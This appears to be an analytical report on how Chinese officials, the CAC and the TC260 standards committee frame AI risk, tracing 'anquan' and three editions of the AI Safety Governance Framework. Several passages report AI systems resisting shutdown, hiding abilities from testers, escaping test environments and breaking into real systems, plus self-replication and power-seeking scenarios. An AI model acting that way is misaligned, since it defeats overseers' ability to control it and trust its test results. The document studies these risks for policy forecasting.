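# How Chinese experts and officials understand AI risk, and whether their views predict AI rules

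## Who makes AI rules in China, and what "anquan" covers

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party directives, provisions scattered across general laws, ministry rules and many technical standards. It has no single AI law. On 3 November 2026, an official of the state planning commission promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Chinese officials, standards writers and scientists have also published increasingly long lists of AI risks. The early lists dealt mostly with censorship and data security. Later ones add AI help with weapons and "loss of control", meaning AI systems that act against human intent in ways people cannot stop or correct.

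Many readers use these lists of AI risks to guess at future rules. If a Chinese standards committee names a risk that no official had named before, such as AI systems that deceive their testers, a forecaster has to compare the chance of a rule on that risk now with the chance if nobody had named it. The difference could be small. Most of the Chinese bodies that write about AI risk cannot issue binding rules. Their documents can also be ambiguous because their central term, anquan (安全), means both "safety" and "security".

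### The bodies and their powers

The Party leads the legislature both in practice and by law. Article 3 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) puts all legislation under Party leadership. Senior leaders steer AI policy partly through Party commissions for cyberspace, science and technology, and national security. Xi Jinping chairs the cyberspace commission, which brings together the heads of the main Party and state bodies, as the China scholar Rogier Creemers told Kuo in *In a League of Its Own* (2023). Very little about the commission's work is public, and DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) found no public report of any of its meetings.

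The National People's Congress, the national legislature, passes the basic statutes on crime, civil matters and state institutions. Its Standing Committee passes most other laws. On 6 November 2026 the committee ratified the agreement that sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The ratification was a diplomatic step and does not count as a domestic AI rule. A bill normally needs three readings. NPC Observer, a site that follows the legislature, estimates that these typically take six to fourteen months, not counting drafting. But lawmakers who broadly agree on a narrow amendment can pass it after one reading, so an AI clause added to an existing law can arrive much sooner than a separate AI law.

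The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which the premier signs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues surveyed the field in late 2024 for *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*. They found no administrative regulations written specifically for AI, but two that overlapped with it, one on network data and one on children online.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's most important AI regulator. The State Council set up its predecessor in 2011 to clean up the internet and manage online news and propaganda. Since 2018 the CAC has formally been under the Party's Central Committee, as "a single institution with two nameplates". It serves as the office of Xi's cyberspace commission under its Party name, and writes rules, grants licences and imposes fines under its state name. According to DigiChina, laws of 2016 and 2021 extended its authority beyond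 online content to cybersecurity, data and privacy. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

The CAC also issued China's main rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and it must review generative AI products before companies offer them to the public. If anyone in China blocked a model over safety concerns, it would probably be the CAC, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. An agency with this history would probably act sooner on what a chatbot tells its users than on the risk that a future system escapes its operators' control.

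Several ministries share the rest of the field, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the US–China summit of May 2026, maps their roles:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. Before ChatGPT it was the only part of the government to raise loss of human control over AI, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*.
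- The Ministry of Public Security pursues cybercrime and supervises how companies protect their networks.
- The Ministry of State Security covers intelligence and threats to the state.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning body whose official spoke in November, has gained influence over AI but concentrates on data centres and industry.

Technical bodies below the ministries produce much of the detailed writing on AI risk. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, drafts most AI safety standards. Under CAC guidance, TC260 and CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for computer networks, publish the AI Safety Governance Framework, the closest thing China has to an official list of severe AI risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has tested AI systems since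 2018 and leads the main industry alliance. None of these three bodies can impose legal duties on companies on its own.

Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the skill to test advanced models and the power to regulate them belong to different institutions. It finds the same gap in Washington. No Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the most capable models and has authority over security, industry and research. A well-informed warning about such models will therefore usually come from someone who has to persuade another institution to act on it.

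### The ladder of instruments

Chinese officials can respond to a risk with instruments ranging from laws to pamphlets. The table lists them, starting with the Party decision because it sets the agenda for the others.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee or a Party commission | None directly; it tells officials what to work on |
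| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; can create any penalty, including detention and criminal punishment |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; any administrative penalty short of detention |
| Ministerial measure | Ministries and the CAC | Binding, but needs a basis in a higher text |
| Mandatory national standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding; nobody may sell or supply a product that fails it |
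| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards administration, after a committee such as TC260 drafts it | Voluntary, with some legal benefits for those who comply |
| Guidance | TC260, the CAC, research institutes | None |

The CAC has done most of its AI rulemaking through ministerial measures. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Under Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), a ministry acting where no law or regulation exists can create only warnings, public criticism and fines up to a ceiling that the State Council sets. The cybersecurity law can provide the legal basis for a CAC measure on what chatbots may tell their users. A measure requiring developers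 to prove they can shut down a runaway system would need a comparable basis, and anyone who predicts such a measure should be able to name the text that provides it.

In 2022 DigiChina doubted whether the CAC's rules counted as ministerial rules, because the CAC belongs to the Party and not to the State Council. The Legislation Law, amended in 2023, now lets "the bodies prescribed by law" make such rules alongside the ministries, which seems to remove most of the doubt.

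Measures are also quick to issue. Sheehan told Colville that the CAC's deepfake rule came out five days before ChatGPT upset the rule's assumptions, and that the agency had a separate rule on generative AI ready a few months later. The legislature could hardly have acted that fast. But when a risk falls under several ministries, they must write a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation, which probably slows action on risks that cut across security, industry and research.

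The *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), available in English from SESEC, lets officials make a national standard mandatory to protect health, life, property, national security or the environment, or to meet basic needs of economic and social management. AI risks could fit several of those grounds, so officials have fairly broad legal scope to make AI standards mandatory. Other standards are only recommended. The state "encourages" companies to adopt them, but calling them "voluntary" is a little misleading because they can have legal consequences. Wang and colleagues point out that a company that follows a recommended standard may gain a presumption of compliance, or useful evidence in court. Companies must also disclose which standards they follow, and they face civil liability if a product falls short of a standard they have disclosed.

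Under Article 16 of the Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and government rules can create penalties, so guidance such as the Framework and TC260's other advisory publications cannot. TC260 still produces guidance as part of its regular work, and in October 2024 it adopted rules for drafting and managing its practice guidelines, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*. Text from guidance can also be adopted into a standard, which a regulator can then use to decide whether a company has complied with a binding measure.

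### One word for safety and security

Anquan can mean "safety" or "security", and Chinese writers sometimes use it to mean both. Translators into English usually have to choose one. Party documents have long used a phrase that Sheehan translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable", which leaves the choice open.

If "anquan" is translated as "safe", the phrase means that an AI system should behave as its designers intended and that its operators should be able to stop it. A reader would then expect rules on testing before release, incident reports and shutdown procedures. If it is translated as "secure", the phrase means that no foreign power should be able to cut off, spy through or manipulate the AI that China depends on, and "controllable" means controllable by the Chinese state rather than by the operator. The matching rules would favour domestic chips and suppliers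 and keep data in China. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Sheehan as saying that the Party has historically meant mainly the second. Anyone who took an early use of the phrase as a sign of worry about runaway AI would therefore have predicted the wrong rules.

Officials also use anquan to mean content control, or keeping AI output within what the Party-state permits. FlagEval, a testing platform run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has a category called "Safety and values" that checks both whether a model "maliciously slanders the CCP" and whether it helps with cyberattacks. A high score in this category could reflect good censorship, good protection against misuse, or some of each.

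The meaning of anquan in Party texts about AI has shifted. Sheehan told Colville that it used to refer mostly to ideological security, political stability and safe content. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets broad policy, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The phrase appeared in the decision's section on public security and public safety, and official explanations grouped it with large-scale industrial accidents. Sheehan took this to be the first reference in such a high-level document to AI safety in something like the Western sense. He based this on the phrase's place in the text and the words around it, which are reasonable evidence of its meaning but only weak evidence of what officials would go on to build. He left open what they would build.

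The same method works for other documents. The neighbouring items in a list, the issuing body and above all the attached tests often show what "anquan" covers, while the title seldom does. For example, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the title of TC260's February 2024 guidance on generative AI as "Basic Safety Requirements", but the guidance's tests cover political control of content along with bias and privacy.

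### Naming, ranking and regulating

In this report, an expert's or official's *understanding of risk* means the dangers they name, how they think each would come about, and how they rank them against each other and against goals such as growth. *Regulatory priority* means which risks the state addresses with a binding rule or a standard, and where regulators direct their enforcement effort and staff. Naming a risk requires the least commitment, because a committee can add an item to a list without deciding whether it matters more than the other items or who would pay to deal with it.

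The TC260 guidance shows how much the two can differ. It encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement, but gave no tests for them. In May 2024 the committee released a draft national standard based on the guidance, which is a more authoritative kind of document. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* found that the draft left out the language on long-term risks. One case proves little about the general pattern. The drafters may have stopped worrying about deception, but a simpler explanation is that a standard needs a test and they had none to offer. The Legislation Law similarly requires the provisions of statutes to be "explicit, specific, issue-targeted and enforceable".

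Economic goals also weaken the link between officials' views of AI risk and the rules they write. According to Sheehan, the CAC softened its generative AI rule between the draft and final text after other parts of the bureaucracy objected that it would sacrifice the industry to censorship. The CAC could have done this without changing its view of the risk. Some statements may also be meant for a foreign audience. For example, an academic known for warning about extreme risk announced the Chinese AI Safety Network in 2024, and the network's website was only in English.

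Regulators also sometimes act first and write the rule afterwards. Nobody could have forecast the DiDi case, for example, from a list of risks. The CAC opened its review of DiDi in July 2021, two days after the company's New York share sale. Eight days later, it published draft rules requiring a review before such listings.

A written rule also doesn't show how much regulators care about the issue. Sheehan says Chinese regulators tend to write broad rules and enforce them selectively. He had expected the CAC to go easy on AI companies after it softened the generative AI rule, until entrepreneurs at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 told him that its officials were still testing models constantly and changing what counted as unacceptable content from week to week. Staffing would be a good measure of the CAC's priorities, but outsiders can't see it. DigiChina reported that the CAC moved its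 enforcement work into a separate bureau in August 2022, but the CAC publishes neither a budget nor an organisation chart, so forecasters mostly have to judge its priorities from its rules and the cases it makes public.

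## What Party leaders and security officials say about AI risk

Xi Jinping and the officials just below him seldom discuss AI risk at length. Most of their statements on it since 2024 have been a clause in a Party decision, a line in a speech or an entry in an emergency plan. The minister of state security gave the most detailed statement in September 2026, when he described six dangers from AI but did not include loss of control.

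### The 2024 plenum and Sheehan's argument

In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum told officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the Party's English translation. A month later, Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this instruction was the latest sign of a rapid shift, in which Chinese scientists had begun to take catastrophic AI risks seriously and the Party's leaders seemed to be following them.

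He traced the idea from an expert committee up to Xi. In September 2021 the committee, which belongs to the science ministry, issued non-binding ethical norms, one of which was to keep AI "always under human control". Over the next year the CAC's first two AI regulations required "safety/security evaluations", but their purpose was to stop politically sensitive content and protect users' economic and social rights. After ChatGPT appeared, some of China's best-known computer scientists warned publicly about extreme risks. Senior academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and have more influence on policy than their American peers, so their warnings could reach the leadership. In October 2023 Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated the committee's phrase about human control almost word for word. A few weeks later China sent a vice minister to Britain's AI Safety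 Summit and signed the summit's declaration on frontier AI.

Sheehan considered the signature weak evidence because the declaration imposed no requirements and China had long worried that other countries would shut it out of international rule-making. The plenum clause was stronger evidence because the Party wrote it to instruct its own officials. Sheehan was confident that "safety" in this clause did not mean censorship, because a separate section of the decision dealt with AI-generated content.

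Sheehan was much less sure what it did mean, and the official commentaries did not settle this. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", none of which is a frontier risk, while an op-ed in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan also thought that China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. Policy advisers often quoted an old Party saying to him and others: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

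### Warnings in 2025

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that a driver who cannot control the brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. He was presenting safety as a condition for going faster, which fits the Party's saying about development. The comparison also suited an audience of foreign executives and politicians.

The following month, the Central Committee and the State Council issued a revised National Emergency Response Plan for Chinese officials, which lists AI security among the hazards it covers. The mention is brief, but if Sheehan read the plenum correctly, an emergency plan is one of the first places where we would expect AI to appear. The plan also gave officials a reason to work out what an AI emergency would look like, and TC260 later wrote emergency-response guidelines for generative AI.

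Xi devoted a Politburo study session to AI in April 2025. He told his colleagues that AI brings "unprecedented" opportunities for development as well as risks and challenges never met before, according to Zhang Xin's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. He called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quoted line doesn't specify the risks, so commentators could supply their own. Zhang's list runs from algorithmic bias and data abuse through deepfakes and job losses to loss of control. Zhang then complains about Western technology blockades.

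The State Council Information Office published a white paper on national security in May 2025 and another on arms control on 27 November. The arms control paper warned of "increasingly prominent" risks involving AI and chemicals that have both civilian and weapons uses. It also called for keeping weapon systems under human control. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that it thought the arms control paper was the first central government policy document to highlight the chemical risk, which implies that the national security paper did not.

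The arms control paper's other sections, on nuclear, biological and cyber issues, mention no risks from AI. The newsletter suggests that the paper may have singled out chemical risks because China wanted to publicize a workshop on AI and chemical safety, which it had recently co-hosted with the international body that polices chemical weapons. That seems more likely than Beijing fearing AI-assisted chemical weapons more than biological ones. Other Chinese government bodies have raised the biological and nuclear risks elsewhere.

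Frontier risk still seems to have been mainly a concern of experts in November 2025. That month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises annually, published a report on AI dangers, including threats to human survival. But according to AI Safety in China, the official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

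### Xi on human control

In July 2026 Xi spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which was also a high-level meeting on global AI governance that year. He asked, "When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?" People's Daily quoted the passage again in November. Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that is anquan and controllable. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he asked the authorities to watch both "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, roughly those that arise inside an AI system and those that follow from its use. He said AI should "always remain under human control".

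Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words as the speech eleven months before the first Framework came out in September 2024, and the science ministry's committee had used them two years before the Initiative. The dates therefore don't quite support Reuters, which presents the speech as a sign that worry about loss of control had spread from the Framework to the highest level of Chinese politics. By 2026 Xi was repeating an established principle in a more prominent setting.

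"Under human control" is clearer than the older term "controllable" AI, but developers still cannot tell from it which systems need a human in charge or what that person must be able to do.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in China Cyberspace, the CAC's journal. The title, as translated by Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, promises a "comprehensive AI security barrier" and the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. The finance site JRJ reprinted the passage on risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen gives them in this order:

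1. **Political security.** More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. "Hostile forces" can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and wage "cognitive warfare" cheaply and at scale.
2. **Cyberattack.** AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malware. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new phase in which AI fights AI.
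3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign spy agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users hand data to foreign AI products. Open-source agents such as "Lobster", a craze in early 2026, can let outsiders take over a device remotely.
4. **Technological monopoly.** Certain countries use export controls, blacklists, industry standards and closed-source ecosystems to hold others back.
5. **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions can amplify bias and blur responsibility, and the law keeps falling behind.
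6. **War.** AI has gone from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

In five of the six risks on Chen's list, the danger comes mainly from other people, usually foreigners. Only the fifth concerns faults in AI systems themselves, and there he writes about bias and liability. The passage on "Lobster", which deals with agents, comes closest to loss of control, but Chen worries that a stranger will seize the agent and does not raise the possibility that it might act against its user on its own. He does not list biological weapons either.

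Chen does not describe the order of these risks as a ranking, and a state security minister would probably begin with political security whatever his subject, because Party doctrine treats it as the foundation of all national security. His decision to put cyberattack second is more informative, because no doctrine obliged him to place it ahead of espionage, his own ministry's core business. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) likewise reports that the newest models' hacking ability was changing how Beijing saw AI, after policymakers had spent years concentrating on more immediate harms such as deepfakes and risks to children.

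Chen makes two complaints about American models that seem to conflict. Under the second risk, he says the models are too dangerous, and under the fourth, that the United States shares too little of its technology. The complaints are consistent if he is worried about the gap between what American and Chinese organisations can do. In that case, the remedy is for China to catch up and for models to be open, and slower development worldwide would help only if it narrowed the gap. Reuters reports an example that Chinese developers might cite. The model-hosting company Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to investigate a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job.

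Chen also chose his examples selectively. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China and did not mention China's own offensive operations. Days earlier, Anthropic had described a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown software flaws. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment. An official worried mainly about AI escaping its operators could have cited that case, although it would have meant criticising a Chinese company.

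Chen's requests are more conventional. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, tougher security reviews, and a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warning. He also wants more research on AI's basic principles, chips and software, and faster work on specific laws covering AI from research to use. Several of these requests follow existing policy. Xi had already called for monitoring and early warning in 2025, and the State Council had promised in May 2026 to speed up a comprehensive AI law (Legal Daily, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法*, 2026). The essay therefore provides little evidence about whether such a law will come. It is better evidence that the security ministry wants a part in writing and enforcing it.

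### Warnings without a slowdown

Chen's essay appeared a day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a proposal to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei, which was rare. Chen did not mention the proposal, and a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), found no sign that Chen had timed his essay as a reply.

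Other parts of the Chinese state did reply. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that the government dismissed the American appeals while warning that AI threatened its political, economic and social stability. Beijing called the appeals "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times. The columnist thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

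The foreign ministry's position was less dismissive than that word suggests. On 15 September, according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026), a reporter asked ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun for China's view of the slowdown and of the risk that AI could help make biological weapons. Guo said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures against loss of control. He promised to guard against "abuse and malicious use" and pointed to version 3.0 of the Framework, which the CAC had released the day before. But he said a few countries or companies could not solve the problem effectively by themselves, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He did not mention biological weapons in his answer.

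Guo accepted that the danger was real but rejected the people who proposed a slowdown. The rejection is understandable, since Amodei had suggested coordination between companies, the United States and "other democracies", which leaves China out. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China fears others will use "security" to restrict its technology. Xi had similarly complained in July about governments that stretch the concept of national security. Donald Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying America was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Rejecting a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that a government thinks the risks are small.

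Chinese leaders' statements are evidence about which AI rules to expect. Rules requiring testing, monitoring and intervention are compatible with everything these leaders have said about development, but a cap on training or a pause would conflict with most of it. Predicting either would require much stronger evidence than a speech about human control.

### Does official "safety" still mean political control?

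In 2025, the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, challenged the idea that Chinese and foreign views of AI safety were converging. It named Sheehan among the Western researchers who believed that "AI safety" in China had started to include the extreme risks that worry people abroad. The group accepted that some Chinese scientists shared these worries, but argued that the Party decides what the term means in practice and puts political security first.

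The China Media Project's main evidence was a set of standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. In sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped write, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. The China Media Project inferred that the companies probably had the standards' kind of safety in mind when they signed, although a Carnegie researcher had cited the pledge as evidence of agreement with Western developers on catastrophic risk.

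The group then asked three chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. All three came from companies that had signed the pledge or helped draft the standards. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek listed none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model suggested a few, along with government-sponsored ones.

The standards are stronger evidence than a clause in a plenum decision, because companies had to act on them. But the standards govern what chatbots say to the public, so political content was always likely to come first. They are much weaker evidence of what "safety" means to officials who plan for disasters or run the security services. Sheehan claimed only that there was a new concern alongside the old ones, and he said himself that the CAC's early evaluations were about content. Much of the disagreement is about which concern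 regulators put first when they write a test.

Later statements support Sheehan on the narrower point. AI entered the national emergency plan within eight months of the plenum. By September 2026, the foreign ministry was raising loss of control unprompted, and the new Framework treated it as a core risk. Sheehan had also named a harder test, whether China would create or empower an institution for frontier AI safety. Change looks slower on that test, since Asia Society still found an "expertise-authority gap" two years later.

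Chen's essay supports the China Media Project's position on priorities, subject to the earlier caution about doctrine. It also suggests a way for frontier risk to gain official attention that neither side described. In Sheehan's account, concern about frontier risk spread from Chinese scientists to the leadership. Chen's essay ranks a frontier risk, AI-enabled cyberattack, second because two American products could threaten Chinese infrastructure. If foreign threats get onto the security ministry's list faster, a new American model with alarming abilities may do more to change Chinese policy than another open letter from scientists. One essay is weak evidence for this, but AFP's reporting also suggests it.

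### How officials use a leader's words

A leader's statement has most of its effect when other officials quote it. In November 2026, People's Daily opened an article on cybersecurity with Xi's questions about thinking machines. On 1 December it used his line about awareness of risk to open an argument for what the article's title called a "safe and controllable" system of AI development. Chen presented his proposals as carrying out the national security reforms in the 15th Five-Year Plan, according to Caixin. An official who wants a new platform or a new power of review needs such a text to cite, and a vaguer text can justify more projects. A speech by Xi therefore raises the chance that some agency will act on AI risk, but it gives little indication of which agency or which risk.

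The phrase about human control appears mostly in statements for foreign audiences, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, those made at the Shanghai conference and, for weapons, the arms control white paper. The 2021 ethical norms are an exception. Texts written mainly for Chinese officials, such as the plenum decision, the emergency plan and Chen's essay, deal more with oversight, emergencies and hostile forces. The sample is small, and the two audiences overlap because everyone involved knows that foreigners also read the domestic texts. Even so, "loss of control" in a ministry's work plan, or in a future essay by someone like Chen, would be stronger evidence of a coming rule than the same words in another speech to foreign delegates.

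## The standards committee's risk framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is probably the most detailed account of AI risk from the Chinese state. The committee has published an edition each September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity week. The editions share a structure, so readers can compare them passage by passage to see what the drafters added, moved or reworded. Leaders' speeches can seldom be compared this way because they are written for different occasions.

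### How the Framework is built

In every edition, TC260 sorts AI risks into classes and pairs them with technical countermeasures. It also proposes "comprehensive governance measures", which a regulator or industry body would have to organise, and guidelines for the people who build and use AI. TC260 kept this "core logic" in the third edition and updated the contents, according to the official release note carried by the Xinhua news agency (新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

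TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), now known as version 1.0, closes with a table that links each of its 26 risks to countermeasures. One entry covers the risk that AI would greatly lower the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Under the technical countermeasures, providers should cut features that people might abuse and better trace how customers end up using their systems, and developers should keep sensitive weapons data out of training. Under the governance countermeasures, officials should grade AI systems by function and use, and register those above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, though the framework gives no figure for it.

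Version 1.0 had two classes of risk. Inherent risks came from flaws in the technology, such as biased training data or models that attackers can trick. Application risks came from how people use AI and fell into four groups: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. The ethical risks ranged from discrimination and changes to employment to AI that escapes human control.

In version 2.0, TC260 added a third class, derivative risks, for AI's wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, and threats to education as examples. The 2024 text of version 1.0 has only two classes, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 newsletter article,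 says it already had three.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three classes and defines them by looking at AI in three ways:

- **Inherent risks** are defects in AI as a technology, including its models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and operating environment.
- **Application risks** arise when people misuse or abuse AI as a tool.
- **Derivative risks** follow from AI as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence. They include shocks to social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly AI that escapes human control.

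| Edition | Classes | Main additions to the risks | Main additions to the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Inherent, application | The starting list, including harmful content, cyberattack, weapons misuse and "uncontrollable" AI | A table linking risks to countermeasures; guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the public |
| 2.0, 15 September 2025 | Inherent, application, derivative | Open-weight models; falling demand for labour; emotional dependence; fuller treatment of weapons knowledge; a sudden "leap" in intelligence | Five risk levels; emergency stops; guidelines for each stage of a system's life; principles for trustworthy AI |
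| 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Inherent, application, derivative | Separate sections on agents, AI in robots and other machines, and attacks on networks; reports of unexpected model behaviour | Regulatory sandboxes; an appendix on managing agents |

The table and some of the commentary make each edition look newer than it was. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment's main reading of version 2.0, presents the exclusion of weapons data from training as one of that edition's countermeasures, but version 1.0 gave the same instruction. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in version 2.0's guidelines, but version 1.0 had 35. TC260 mainly changed how the measures were arranged, grouping them by stage, from development to use, instead of by who should act. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) similarly describes a move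 from a static list of risks to governance over the whole life of a system.

### Loss of control in the three editions

Version 1.0 covered loss of control in one sentence, under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". According to TC260's English text, AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The Reuters report in The Straits Times words this more cautiously, as events that "could not be ruled out".

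The table at the back of version 1.0 suggests that the committee had little idea what to do about this risk. It lists only one technical countermeasure, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. An emergency control at a power company would do little about a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. The table lists the same measure against AI's disruption of the "traditional social order".

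Version 2.0 added a first step to the scenario, in which AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It might then gather resources, replicate itself and seek power. TC260 also added a fifth governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation on the CAC's website, reported by The Straits Times, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

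The countermeasures improved too. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 now suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A new appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and called for a system that leaves the final decision to people at critical stages. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer of version 2.0, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of its most important updates.

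By 2026, TC260 was no longer writing only about the future. In the preface to version 3.0, it writes that AI already shows signs of self-accelerating improvement. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will outrun people's ability to predict and control it. The language is mild for such a large claim, but it appears in the preface, where a busy official is most likely to see it.

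Under inherent risks, TC260 adds an entry for models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. A box beside it lists industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities or actions from testers, or left isolated test environments and broke into real systems. The box names no model or company. It may refer to the July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, but several other incidents that year would also fit. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes systems harder to control and interrupt, and their safety test results harder to trust.

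The entry and the box describe behaviour that a laboratory can test, such as whether a model stops on command, or whether it performs worse when given evidence that a high score will count against it. Neither depends on a machine becoming self-aware or wanting power, which nobody knows how to test. Version 3.0 is therefore more useful to standards writers than TC260's 2024 guidance on generative AI, which mentioned deception but had no test for it. The box also gives them reason for caution, because a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe.

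Loss of control now appears in all three classes of risk. Unexpected model behaviour is an inherent risk, an agent that decides on its own to attack a network is an application risk, and escape from human control is a derivative risk. This arrangement is untidy but may be useful, because model developers can work on the first problem and companies that deploy agents can work on the second without waiting for agreement about the third.

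The governing principle has also changed, and TC260's main example under it is now out-of-control agents. The principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and says that AI must always remain under human control. Most of this wording comes from Xi's statements of 2025 and 2026. The preface also refers to four "questions of the times" about AI, which appear to be the ones he posed in Shanghai. The principle is therefore weak evidence of what the drafting team's experts think. The box, which discusses models that hide their abilities from testers, is better evidence because no leader's speech required the experts to write about that.

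"Loss of control" refers to different things in versions 1.0 and 2.0, so searching for the phrase alone can mislead. In version 1.0 it appears in a passage on self-driving cars and medical systems that fail after misuse or an outside attack. In version 2.0 TC260 uses it to mean losing control of knowledge about weapons.

### What version 2.0 added on weapons, open models and society

One of the main additions in 2025 was a passage on how weapons knowledge could reach non-experts, a risk TC260 had already raised in less detail. Sheehan and Singer read it as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with both civilian and military uses during training. TC260 also warned that extremists and terrorists might get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to write its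 answer.

If the drafters are right about retrieval, their main countermeasure is incomplete, because removing weapons data from training does not stop a model from looking up documents later. TC260's list also differs slightly from CBRN, the usual foreign list. It includes missiles alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the quoted passages do not mention radiological weapons.

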